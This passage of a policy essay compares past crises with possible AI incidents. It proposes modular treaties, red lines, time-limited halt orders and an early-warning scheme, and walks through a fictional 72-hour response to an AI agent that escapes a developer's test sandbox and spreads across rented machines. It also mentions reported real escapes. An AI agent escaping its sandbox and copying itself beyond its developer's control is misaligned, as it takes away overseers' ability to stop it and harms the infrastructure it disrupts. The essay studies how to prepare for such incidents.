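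Basel III, a set of rules on how much of their own money banks must hold against losses, took about 27 months. It came from an existing committee of bank supervisors, founded in 1974. Thal Larsen, in *Watchdogs strike back*, credited the committee with moving quickly, since the previous rules had taken a decade. The new rules raised the minimum for one kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

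Lall (2012) judged in *From failure to failure* that Basel III fell far short of what its creators had wanted. The Basel Committee did not finish the last main part until December 2017, and each country still had to write the rules into its own law.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Governments did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, and they had no draft to start from. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, about 64 months after the declaration.

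Countries still cannot sign the WHO pandemic agreement until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria and the medicines developed from them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Developing countries fear that they will hand over samples and genetic data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the data, which would make it hard to hold a company to any promise (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). In September 2026, some delegations said they saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, members set May 2027 as their target, more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

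A draft alone might not have prevented this. WHO members already had a model for the annex in the scheme for sharing influenza viruses they agreed on in 2011, but they disagreed about who should benefit. AI negotiators could face the same dispute. A country asked to hand over the logs of an attack will want the defensive tools others build from them, so negotiators would do well to settle the terms of that exchange early.

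### WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering an internet address the program was checking.

Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response to WannaCry, mostly through informal contacts with private experts, and the government later strengthened its arrangements for such attacks. No international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to do the same across borders, and little international reform followed. Chatham House still sees narrow technical crises as promising, because people accept the experts' authority. That authority does seem to help with repairing computers, but WannaCry gives little reason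 to expect that an AI incident of that size would lead to a treaty.

### Crises that changed little

Chernobyl and the collapse of Lehman Brothers make crises seem more likely to lead to reform than they are, because people remember them partly for the reforms that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues include COVID-19 and climate change as warnings, but five or six well-known cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to binding rules. A fair test would count how many of all the serious accidents in a field led to such rules. In nuclear power, Three Mile Island produced only intergovernmental guidelines. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening the nuclear safety convention, but in 2015 its members adopted a non-binding declaration.

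Governments also sometimes agree to binding rules without a crisis. In September 2024, the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty exempts national security and gives governments wide discretion in how they apply it to private companies. A crisis may still be necessary for rules that would stop a powerful country from training a model it wants.

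| Crisis | What governments already had | First result | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Model agreements from 1967 | Guidelines after five to six years | A treaty, which needed another accident |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The same models, plus the guidelines | Two conventions in 5 months | Reactor safety convention: 98 months |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Two international bodies and earlier bank rules | Financial Stability Board in 7 months | Basel III: 27 months for the main text |
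| WannaCry, 2017 | A British cyber centre, but no international equivalent | Reform within Britain | International rules: little change |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO, its health regulations and an influenza scheme | Pandemic Agreement in 64 months | Annex: unfinished |

Officials got quick results where they already had a text or an institution and asked little of anyone. Warning a neighbour about radiation causes a government some embarrassment, but meeting a safety standard can mean rebuilding a reactor. Preparation probably speeds up easy commitments more reliably than hard ones.

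### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the latest part of that period.

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in the five months that the Chernobyl conventions took, and by a factor of slightly more than 100 in the 27 months that Basel III took. If models could do ten-hour tasks when a crisis began, they could do 24-hour tasks after five months, and tasks that take half a year of full-time work after 27 months.

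These figures are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If it is seven months, task length grows about 14-fold over 27 months, and the ten-hour task becomes a task of less than four weeks. Over the 64 months of the Pandemic Agreement, a four-month doubling time gives more than 65,000-fold growth, which nobody should treat as a forecast. Progress could slow if chips or money run short, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, and a model that can handle tasks 100 times longer is not necessarily 100 times more dangerous.

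Even the slower rate is a problem for a treaty with fixed technical limits. The treaty should therefore set out duties in its main text and put the limits in an annex that members can change by vote. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way. Its members can tighten the limits on gases it already covers without ratifying a new agreement.

### What to have ready

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in modules, so that governments can use the ones that suit the crisis. The drafts would set each module's scope, main duties and wording in advance, and leave disputes over enforcement and cost until later. The report's precedent is an American-led draft on a group of warming gases, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. No disaster forced that decision, so a good draft can also be useful without a crisis.

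| Module | What members would promise | When they might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | To tell affected countries about an escaped model within hours | Now |
| Assistance | To lend investigators, computing power and defensive tools | Now, at least among allies |
| Emergency halt | To stop one kind of test or training run for a fixed period | After a serious scare |
| Inspection | To let others check that the halt is real | Once both sides trust the equipment |
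| Training limits | To keep large runs below an agreed size or capability | Probably last |

Red lines would determine when each module applies. "Loss of human control" is a poor red line because experts could argue about it for weeks. "A model has run for an hour on a computer that its developer does not control" is better, since investigators could often check it within a day.

Officials also need to know whom to call. The 1986 warning convention requires contact points that are available at all times, and the IAEA runs a centre that is open day and night. In May 2005, the IAEA tested the system in a two-day exercise simulating an accident at a Romanian plant. The US–China channel for AI incidents should likewise have named duty officers, interpreters and regular test calls.

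Chatham House suggests the network of AI institutes as the body with a mandate to act. Governments would have to give the institutes a formal role in emergencies and could start with joint response teams among allies. China, which is outside the network, would need a separate link. National laws would also need to give governments emergency powers, like the shutdown order proposed in California, and the right to demand data from developers quickly.

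Early warning could prevent or shorten some crises. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system based on the Basel III banking rules for models that companies use internally. Evaluators would report dangerous abilities, thefts or escapes to a government office, which would pass the reports to standing teams for hacking, biology, loss of control and sabotage. The riskier a model looked, the more isolation and outside testing its developer would have to provide. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities rose unusually fast.

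One of Mehta's indicators estimates how much harm a model could do by multiplying its training compute by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. For example, a public chatbot with compute of 50, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 1 would score 25. An unreleased agent in a sandbox, with compute of 100, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.01, would score only 0.9, although it would be more dangerous than the chatbot if the sandbox failed, as OpenAI's did in July. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a minimum for reach, but calls it "small". For a model that can hack, the minimum should be large enough to reflect the chance of an escape. The system is an untested proposal, and the American agencies that would run it have no power to demand the reports.

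### Making emergency powers end

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. A 1976 law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

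A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date, is weak if the people who hold the power can easily renew it. An order to halt AI training could expire after 14 days unless a court or legislature extended it on fresh evidence, with a limit on the number of extensions. Opponents of AI safety rules would be more likely to accept a power limited in this way before a crisis. But a halt could end while the threat continued, so the law should let officials issue a new order if they can show that the threat remains.

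### The first 72 hours of a fictional incident

Suppose that late on a Friday, container terminals in Rotterdam, Singapore and Shanghai lose the software that schedules their cranes. The staff suspect ransomware. After four hours, Dutch investigators conclude from the logs that an AI agent is responsible, but they do not know whose. Their duty officer calls the other institutes, and the foreign ministry calls Beijing on a separate line.

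At hour 6, the officers send every frontier developer a list of the internet addresses and stolen passwords that the agent used. Each developer has three hours to check the list against its own records, and under a prior agreement, answering is not an admission of liability. At hour 9, a Californian company finds a match. One of its agents escaped from a test the night before and is running on rented machines. The company stops the test and every other run that relies on the same isolation. In the real attack in July, OpenAI reportedly took several days to make this connection.

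Washington sends a formal warning at hour 10. Much like the form in the 1986 convention, it includes when and where the accident began, the suspected cause, how the accident might develop and what the country has done so far. It also includes whether a copy of the model's weights has left the company.

The agent controls 100 machines at hour 9, and the number doubles every six hours. If cloud providers cut it off at hour 15, they have to clean 200 machines. If their lawyers need another 18 hours to approve the cutoff, the providers have to clean 1,600. The providers should therefore have agreed beforehand on what evidence they need to cut off an agent.

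By hour 18, a rumour is spreading in China that the United States attacked Shanghai on purpose. Experts from the four countries publish a short list of facts that all of them have checked, and a list of what they do not yet know. The statement might not convince the public, but it gives leaders something to rely on when they speak to each other.

At hour 30, investigators find that three other developers use the same faulty sandbox software. Two governments order a 14-day halt to tests that depend on it. A third can only request a halt, because it has no legal power to order one. At hour 48, someone finds a copy of the agent on a small company's server in a country that has joined none of these arrangements. The country's police agree to help, but they have no staff working at weekends.

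At hour 72, ministers agree to apply the warning and assistance modules provisionally and to send experts to a drafting meeting within four weeks. They put off inspections because China and the United States have not tested the equipment.

An exercise should use real phone numbers and record how long each step takes. The organisers could make it harder by having one developer deny responsibility, or by making the alarm false. Governments also need practice standing down, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed.

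### If the first crisis is the last

Preparing for a crisis helps only if people survive it and can still control the technology afterwards. Some people fear that an advanced model could escape permanently, leaving no second chance. This is a serious objection to relying on a crisis, but governments could still prepare for one by having the agreements take effect after a near miss, before any disaster. The same concern favours adopting the warning and assistance modules now, while an accident is more likely to be small.

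Politicians may also use the prospect of a future crisis as an excuse to do nothing today. The years after Three Mile Island offer some evidence of this, because governments put off a proposed convention until after Chernobyl, the kind of accident it was meant for. A treaty might not have made Soviet officials honest, but it would have given neighbouring countries a legal right to accurate information. The easiest way to tell whether a government is preparing or stalling is to check whether it has published a draft agreement and run an exercise.

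A crisis could also make the race worse. Leaders who see how much damage a model can do may decide they need to build a stronger one before anyone else does, particularly if they blame a rival.

### Did 2026 open a window?

By early December 2026, almost five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, about as long as governments took to agree on the Chernobyl conventions after that accident. In that time, governments and companies produced several appeals and voluntary agreements, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel. None of these measures yet bound a frontier developer to stop a dangerous training run.

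The July attack only partly met the four conditions. Experts did not agree that it revealed a deep danger, and the existing international channels had no authority over developers. Most of the confirmed harm fell on a few companies, so other countries had less reason to insist on rules that Washington opposed.

The incidents created an opportunity for voluntary promises and perhaps for state laws. In their effect on international reform, they look more like Three Mile Island, which led to guidelines, than Chernobyl, which led to the 1986 conventions. Those guidelines at least gave the conventions' drafters wording they could use. The US–China statements are still too vague to serve that purpose. Negotiators could borrow more from the American agencies' definition of a "control incident" and California's proposed 48-hour deadline.
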